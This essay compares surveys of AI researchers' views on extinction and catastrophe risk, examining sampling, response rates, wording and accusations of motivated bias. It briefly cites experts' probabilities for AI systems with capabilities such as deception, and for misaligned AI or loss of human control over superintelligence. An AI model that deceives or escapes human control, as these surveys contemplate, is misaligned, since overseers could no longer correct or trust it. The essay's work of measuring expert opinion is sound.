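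The paper also reports results that don't suit people who worry about extinction. Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. They thought Stuart Russell's problem, that AI may take requests too literally, was important and difficult, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. The movement pays people to work on that problem, so an organiser who was selecting results to please funders could have left this one out.

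The timing of the latest release might also raise suspicion. In October 2025, Grace said the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they came out eleven months later, in the same month as a huge public argument about extinction. Whatever the reason for the delay, it can't have affected answers that researchers gave in December 2024. A better test of the organisers' influence is whether surveys run by people with other views get different results.

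### Fear as advertising

The best-known accusations against the industry date from October 2023. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

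Neither of them was talking about a survey. The 2023 ESPAI had only just closed, and AI Impacts didn't publish the results until January.

LeCun made a similar charge in May 2026. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quotes him telling people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He was mainly talking about jobs, and recommended listening to economists instead. He mentioned extinction only when he said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause it.

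The latest accusation, from September 2026, is that Anthropic engaged in "fear marketing." It was aimed at what staff had said in public. According to Axios, Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and Anthropic's planned share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. Hubinger, who backed Coxon, leads Anthropic's alignment science team.

A share sale on that scale is a strong motive, but the posts were an odd way to promote the company. Hubinger said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which most companies wouldn't want investors to read. Coxon had just quit. Axios also points out that prominent people had been giving similar estimates for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going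 "really, really badly". The share sale can't explain those earlier estimates, though it may have affected how people heard the warning.

### From executives to anonymous researchers

Even if every executive is exaggerating, that doesn't explain why a doctoral student would answer 10 percent in an anonymous survey. No company's sales depend on her answer, and her employer won't see it. Ng and LeCun didn't explain this because they weren't discussing surveys.

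Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague, hyped-up notions like those in the survey were serving as a "smokescreen" that hid more urgent problems. His complaint is about what other people do with the results. It doesn't explain why the respondents, including van Erven himself, answered as they did.

There is at least one real link between the two accusations. Tallinn, who helps direct one of the survey's funders, led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021. A cynic could say that an Anthropic investor helped pay for a survey that makes the company's products look powerful. But Tallinn had supported work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed, and his investment gives the respondents no reason to exaggerate.

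The charge against executives discredits the survey only if their interests influenced the respondents' answers. That could have happened in three ways, each with consequences that can be partly checked against the data.

Respondents might have exaggerated on purpose to help their employers, but many would have had to lie without coordination, for a benefit that hardly any of them would notice. In 2023, 58 percent of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If a little over 200 of them privately believed the chance was lower than that, the true median would have been below 5 percent. It's possible that this many people lied, but nearly 500 would have had to do so for the true share giving at least 10 percent to be 20 percent instead of 38.

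A subtler bias is possible, because everyone in AI, including academics, gains when the field looks powerful. Professors need grants and students, and it's flattering to think that one's work could transform or end the world. If this bias drove the answers, respondents should have given high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and many did give some weight to both. But the average probabilities for these outcomes fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, as AI became much more fashionable. The bias is still hard to rule out, because nearly everyone surveyed has the same incentive, which leaves no disinterested group for comparison.

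Researchers might also have come to sincerely believe the executives' warnings, as LeCun thinks some teenagers have. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most researchers think the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities. So industry clearly influences the field, but researchers who resent that influence may not believe everything executives tell them.

Warnings from company leaders don't seem to have caused researchers' worry, since the median probability they gave an extremely bad outcome was already 5 percent in 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic didn't exist. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, company leaders signed a public statement about extinction and Amodei testified to the US Senate, yet the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell. Differences in who finished the survey may explain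 some of that fall, but there is no sign of a surge. Executives' warnings could have contributed to the small rise in 2024, as could progress in AI.

Hype may have had more effect on the forecast dates. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and LeCun complains that companies oversell what their products can do. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in between, and they gave researchers a good reason to change their minds.

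### Industry and academia compared

If commercial interests raised the estimates, industry researchers should give higher ones than academics. Grace and colleagues report the 2023 medians for both groups.

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| HLMI turns out extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| HLMI turns out on balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| HLMI has a more or less neutral effect | 20% | 20% |
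| HLMI turns out on balance good | 30% | 25% |
| HLMI turns out extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |

Industry researchers were no more worried than academics and slightly more hopeful, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the accusation were true.

Because so many people answer exactly 5 percent, two groups can have that same median even if 30 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other answer 10 percent or more. Means or shares by sector would be a better test, but Grace and colleagues don't report them. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 round has no sector breakdown.

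"Industry" also includes many companies other than those Ng and LeCun accused. Researchers at a bank or a car maker gain nothing from Anthropic's share price, so the comparison can't show whether staff at the leading AI companies exaggerate. But the survey probably underrepresents those staff, so they are less likely to have produced the overall result.

In a survey from the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers in firms with those elsewhere. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Seven percent of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of those in universities and research organisations. Almost none named AI's environmental impact, compared with 2 percent of the university group.

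The question about the public covered AI's risks in general, so a worker who thinks the public is too anxious about deepfakes might still fear extinction. About 77 percent of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the company group was smaller. With those limits in mind, the result suggests that working for a company makes people more inclined to reassure the public than to frighten it. This makes sense because most employees would rather think their work is safe.

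The accusation about regulation is harder to test, because the ESPAI's published results don't include a question about it. The closest one is about which pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic. In 2023, 35 percent chose a slower pace and 39 percent a faster one. That split doesn't look like the result of a group exaggerating a danger to get AI restricted. But respondents had to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, so someone who wanted rules that slowed down only their rivals could have given any answer.

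### How much a motive should count

Suppose a reader thinks there's a 50 percent chance that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 percent or more. A good neutral survey might report this 90 percent of the time if it's true and 10 percent of the time if it's false. After seeing that result, the reader should be 90 percent confident that it's true.

Suppose the organisers are biased, and would report the same result 95 percent of the time if it's true and 50 percent of the time if it's false. The reader's confidence should still rise, but only from 50 percent to about 66 percent. If the organisers would have reported that result whatever the answers were, the survey is worthless and the reader should stay at 50 percent. The bias is no reason to go lower, because a worthless survey isn't evidence that researchers are unconcerned.

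A motive is a reason to check how easily the organisers could have produced a false result. Public data, a fixed list of invitations and a comparison between sectors all make that harder. These safeguards help whether or not Grace is honest, so they are worth more than her assurances.

Weiss-Blatt skips this step in the comparison with Kennedy. People can reject his claims about vaccines without knowing his motives, because large studies contradict them. The comparison is also slightly off because AI Impacts was measuring what other people think. A closer match would be an anti-vaccine activist who polled thousands of doctors and published their answers. Readers would be right to inspect the questions and the sample closely, but if both were sound, they would learn something about what doctors think.

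The skeptics have interests too. When LeCun accused other companies of regulatory capture, his employer was giving away its Llama models, and strict rules on open-source AI would have hurt it. He has since founded AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different approach from today's language models, so he gains if people think his competitors oversell their products. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, many of which would suffer if regulation made AI more expensive to build. Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the survey's choice of conferences, works for Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models openly.

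The critics' own interests don't make them wrong. Ng's claim about lobbying is true or false depending on what the companies asked governments for, and Mitchell's point about ethics conferences would be just as good coming from someone with no stake in the debate. Weiss-Blatt has written a book about the backlash against technology companies, so her reputation is tied to the idea that the public panics too easily. By the standard she applied to AI Impacts, readers could ignore her article. But she was right that only 149 and 162 people had answered the two extinction questions, as anyone can confirm from the data AI Impacts released.

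## Do surveys run by other people find the same thing?

If the organisers' beliefs shaped the ESPAI results, people with other beliefs should get different results. Skeptics most often counter the ESPAI with a figure from University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk. The UCL team doesn't share Katja Grace's outlook, and they complain in their paper that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones.

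### Whom UCL asked, and how it sorted the answers

The UCL team built its list from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team took 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories, identified 165,226 authors, and e-mailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This list is much broader than the ESPAI's and includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Recipients got two reminders and no payment.

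The final analysis covers 4,260 people, more than any ESPAI round. Three quarters of them said their job mostly involved AI.

Respondents answered the question about worries in their own words, and 3,718 wrote something. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into draft categories, which the team revised and applied to the rest. The final list had 51 categories, and the team assigned up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4 percent, or about 126 people.

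### Why 3 percent and 5 percent can both be true

UCL's 3 percent is the share of people whose main worry was existential risk, while the ESPAI's 5 percent is the probability of catastrophe that a typical respondent gave. A researcher could be almost certain that AI will flood the internet with fake videos and also see a 5 percent chance that it will permanently disempower humanity. Asked what worries her most, she may well name the videos, because they are already here. If every researcher were like her, UCL would find nobody whose main worry was existential risk, and the ESPAI would find a median of 5 percent.

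The opposite could also happen. If 3 percent of researchers were certain of extinction and everyone else thought it impossible, UCL would still get 3 percent, but the ESPAI median would be zero.

Participants in the 2023 ESPAI held both attitudes. More of them worried about false information than about any of the other ten harms listed, and their median answer to the extinction question was still 5 percent.

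The UCL survey also contains evidence that its open question misses a lot of concern. Only 3.8 percent of answers mentioned inequality, but when the team asked directly, a large majority of respondents said they worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. Similarly, 4 percent named privacy as their main worry, although the use of data without consent was among the three harms respondents ticked most often on a list.

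Responsible AI UK drew that conclusion about extinction in the headline of the team's own article, asking whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answering, "Our survey suggests not". The team is more careful in the article itself, warning that the 3 percent isn't the full story.

The figure gives some evidence about researchers' priorities, which the ESPAI's extinction question can't measure. Someone who seriously believed in a 5 percent chance of extinction, and weighed risks by what was at stake, would probably rank it above fake videos. Few did, so most researchers either don't weigh risks this way, think of the catastrophe as remote, or aren't confident in their estimate. A skeptic can fairly cite the UCL result to argue that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main concern, but it doesn't support the claim that they think the chance is negligible.

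### The neighbouring categories

The 3.4 percent also depends on how the UCL team categorized answers. The team used separate codes for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). One respondent whose answer was coded as disempowerment predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. That outcome would count under the ESPAI's extinction question if it were severe and permanent.

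The five shares add up to 12 percent, but one answer could have several codes, so between 4 and 12 percent of people mentioned at least one of these subjects. Some of them weren't thinking of a catastrophe. An example under alignment and control is about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves people's interests. Some of the people who wrote about malicious use may have had weapons of mass destruction in mind, which the general version of the ESPAI question would also cover, but one of them made a point of saying that the worry was not about superintelligent AI going rogue.

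O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. That fits poorly with their finding that 51 percent think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, though they didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had something fairly ordinary in mind. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. The first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Evidently most people who expect AGI see AI as more than just another technology, even though they aren't preoccupied with extinction.

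The two surveys agree on the broadest question, which is how AI's benefits compare with its risks. In UCL's survey, 87 percent thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 percent thought that the risks were greater. Most ESPAI participants in 2023 also expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones. However, Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten of UCL's respondents disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed.

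### One survey, three response rates

UCL sent 99,516 invitations, and its response rate depends on whom one counts as having responded.

| Who counts | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Everyone who completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Everyone in the final analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which is legitimate because the standard they cite allows organisers to count partial answers. A critic can also correctly divide the published sample by the number of invitations and get 4 percent, roughly half the reported rate.

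The analysis left out more than 1,000 people who were recorded as completing the questionnaire, because it included only those who had agreed to take part on a consent form. Presumably many of those left out clicked "no" and the software recorded them as finished. The true response rates may also be a little higher than in the table, since some of the e-mail addresses must have been out of date. If a tenth of the e-mails never arrived, the 7.6 percent would become 8.5 percent.

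About 16 percent of the people invited to the 2023 ESPAI opened it and 13 percent finished, compared with 7.6 and 5.3 percent for the UCL survey. The ESPAI's $50 payment probably explains much of the difference. About 10 percent answered the 2024 ESPAI, which was still a higher rate than UCL's.

### Surveys about AI in general

Three other surveys come up in this argument, although none of their best-known results is about extinction.

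The AAAI, the scholarly society whose fellows Etzioni polled, published a report on the future of the field in 2025. According to The Decoder, 24 experienced researchers worked on the report, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey, two thirds of them from academia and 53 percent from North America. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

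This result has little bearing on the ESPAI's, though it may appeal to people who find talk of extinction overblown. A researcher can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will reach AGI and still expect another approach to succeed. The general version of the ESPAI's extinction question also allows time for new approaches to be developed. Another AAAI result is harder to cite in support of either side. Asked to choose, 77 percent of respondents prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

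Luye Bao and two colleagues published a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that about 8 percent of those invited responded. Bao's team found the scientists through Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and wrote only to the corresponding author of each paper. The team then used a statistical method to group scientists with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41 percent of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Another 21 percent had a positive view, compared with 4 percent of the public.

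The 41 percent resemble the many ESPAI participants who gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. But Bao's team measured views of AI's effects on society, so "high risks" could mean anything from job losses to deaths.

The Pew Research Center also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences, in a study published in 2025. The experts were more optimistic about AI than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation. The results don't support the idea that only alarmists want AI regulated, though people can want regulation without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

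### Surveys about catastrophe

Four more surveys ask about disasters, each with a different definition.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language technology whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed. The headline on Improve the News' *Survey* turned this into 36 percent of researchers who "fear" such a catastrophe.

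Agreeing that something is plausible doesn't commit a person to much, since one person may use the word for a 1 percent chance and another only for 20 percent or more. The 36 percent therefore can't confirm or contradict a median of 5 percent, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that only people recruited by AI Impacts take such disasters seriously. Michael's sample was small. Of its 480 participants, 327 had published enough to belong to the group he wanted to represent, and they made up about 5 percent of that group.

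*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming numbers. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read the others' anonymous responses, and then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds. They rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, first assuming that nobody takes extra precautions, and then assuming that reasonable ones are in place.

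Respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no extra precautions were taken. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With extra precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

These figures look far worse than the ESPAI's, especially since they cover only five years, but the threshold for a catastrophe is far lower. This study counts anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as damage to democracy. An event can meet that threshold and still be far less severe than human extinction, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005 with more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that some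 experts may have focused on a kind of harm that was easy to quantify. The published figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

In a press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the organisers warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect one another. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. One of the organisers also calls the results "a call to arms" in the release.

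The Delphi method addresses one complaint about the ESPAI, since the experts had to explain their answers and could revise them, but it doesn't address self-selection. According to GlobeNewswire, the participants specialise in assessing AI risk. Skeptics suspect the ESPAI of attracting such people by accident, but Saeri and colleagues sought them out. The researchers say their figures summarise what experts believe and aren't measured frequencies.

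### The October 2026 survey

The newest results come from the technology news site Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes this survey, reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, and that unease was no longer confined to safety campaigners.

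The Romanian site Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 percent wanted to slow development, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace. Those percentages fit 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102, so the "more than half" who wanted a slowdown or a halt were 56 people. Even if Cybernews had picked its participants at random, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent.

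The French magazine Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. That is close to the 41 percent who did so in 2023 on the hundred-year version of the ESPAI question. The match is encouraging for the ESPAI but could easily be luck, given the margin of error and the three years between the surveys. "Catastrophe" may also have covered milder events than that question does.

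Cybernews also asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years. Of its respondents, 37.9 percent chose human misuse, 28.2 percent chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4 percent chose misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. By comparison, alignment and control got 4 percent in UCL's survey.

Much of the gap probably comes from the format, though opinion may also have shifted in the two years between the surveys, and the samples were different. The Cybernews respondents picked from a few broad options, while the UCL team divided free answers among 51 codes, which makes nearly all the percentages small. Human misuse ranked above misaligned AI in both surveys, so the UCL team's finding about priorities is better supported than its 3 percent figure.

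A Swedish newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, came closest to the ESPAI's wording. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. Fifty people chosen by a newspaper can't represent the field. The ESPAI asks for a number, however, so people who share the third group's view have no good way to express it there, which is part of what the UCL team objects to.

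### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Participants | Answers | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (general version) |
| ESPAI, 2024 | Authors at the same venues | 1,580 analysed | 10% | 51% gave at least 10% (all versions) |
| Language technology, 2022 | Published researchers in the field | 480 | About 5% of the target group | 36% found an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible |
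| UCL, 2024 | Authors of papers on a preprint archive | 4,260 analysed | 4.3% to 7.6% | 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry |
| AAAI, 2025 | Mostly academics | 475 | – | 76% doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI |
| Bao, 2025 | Corresponding authors of journal articles | 2,352 | 8% | 41% saw high risks and high benefits |
| Pew, 2025 | Authors and speakers at AI conferences | 1,013 | – | More optimistic than the public, but also in favour of more regulation |
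| Delphi, 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | 272 | – | 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Authors of AI papers | 103 | – | 55% wanted to slow or pause advanced AI |

Among the surveys in the table with a known response rate, the ESPAI has the highest, and its 2023 sample is the second largest, after UCL's. Anyone who rejects the ESPAI for having too few answers or too low a response rate also has to reject most of the other surveys in the table.

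### Do skeptics apply the same standard?

The best-known critics of the ESPAI's sample can't be accused of favouring UCL's survey, because they published before UCL had sent any invitations. Sundin and Weiss-Blatt wrote in spring 2023, and Scientific American published its article in January 2024. People do show favouritism when they repeat those critics' arguments against the ESPAI and then cite UCL's 3 percent as the truth. Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, which had 80 answers to one question about dates, is an older case of a skeptic relying on a small survey.

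Sundin divided answers by invitations to get a response rate of 4 percent for one version of the ESPAI's extinction question. The same method gives 3.7 percent for UCL's question about worries (3,718 answers from 99,516 invitations). The figure is more damaging for UCL, because some of the ESPAI's missing answers belonged to participants who never saw that version. The UCL team doesn't report showing its question to only some participants, so nearly everyone missing from its total ignored the invitation, gave up or left the box empty.

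If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond to the UCL survey, the share of everyone invited whose main worry is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 percent. Nobody believes either extreme, but a skeptic who says that the majority who didn't answer the ESPAI might think differently can't assume that the majority who didn't answer UCL's survey agree with its respondents.

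Grace and colleagues compared people who answered with people who didn't, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report no such comparison, but they acknowledge that their survey probably has some self-selection bias, because people interested in its questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

Their own case against the ESPAI mostly avoids the double standard because it rests on the survey's wording. They call Bao's survey "more robust" even though it had fewer participants than the 2023 ESPAI and about half the response rate, which is consistent if they care more about the questions than about how many people answer. They are less consistent when they criticize some widely reported surveys for small samples but then cite the AAAI's 475 answers as a good example without giving a response rate.

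The argument about motives applies to UCL as well. Its researchers conclude that policymakers should stop "speculating on future potential risks" and deal with the harms that already concern the public. Weiss-Blatt would call that an inherent bias if it came from an organisation on the other side. The UCL researchers also had more room to influence their result than AI Impacts, because they had to decide which answers counted as existential risk, whereas the ESPAI's participants typed a number. Nothing suggests that they abused that freedom. They expected AI researchers to differ markedly from the public, but reported that the two groups largely agreed about AI's harms.

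### Do people who raise the alarm?

Some people who cite surveys to warn about AI would also apply a double standard, dismissing UCL's result because more than nine in ten people ignored the e-mail but quoting Cybernews's survey of 103 researchers. Neither Playtech.ro nor Alliancy reports how many people Cybernews invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate. Playtech.ro does warn that the results aren't a consensus of the scientific community.

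Improve the News sets out a typical argument of this kind, that if one third of researchers warn of a major catastrophe, it's time to pause. Those researchers had agreed only that a catastrophe was plausible, nearly two thirds of the participants hadn't agreed to that, and the survey covered about a twentieth of its field. In the Cybernews survey, where researchers could ask for a pause directly, fewer than one in six did.

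The Delphi study needs the same care. Its introduction reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. That was the AI experts' median, and the introduction omits the superforecasters' median, which was much lower. A campaigner who quotes "18 of 24 risks" without the $100 billion threshold would mislead people much as Tristan Harris did when he left "disempowerment" out of the ESPAI question.

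Either side could also quote Field's survey selectively, since most respondents wanted AI researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks but many called such risks overstated.

These surveys deserve about equal trust on sampling, so the next thing to compare is what each one asked. None of the other organisers in the table put the ESPAI's extinction question to a large random list of researchers, so none of them has repeated that part of the survey. If UCL ran its survey again, it could do this at almost no extra cost by showing the question to a random half of its participants. About 2,000 people would answer, giving a margin of error of about 2 points. AI Impacts could add UCL's open question to the next ESPAI in the same way. If both teams then got similar answers to both questions, neither side could blame the other's organisers for the result.
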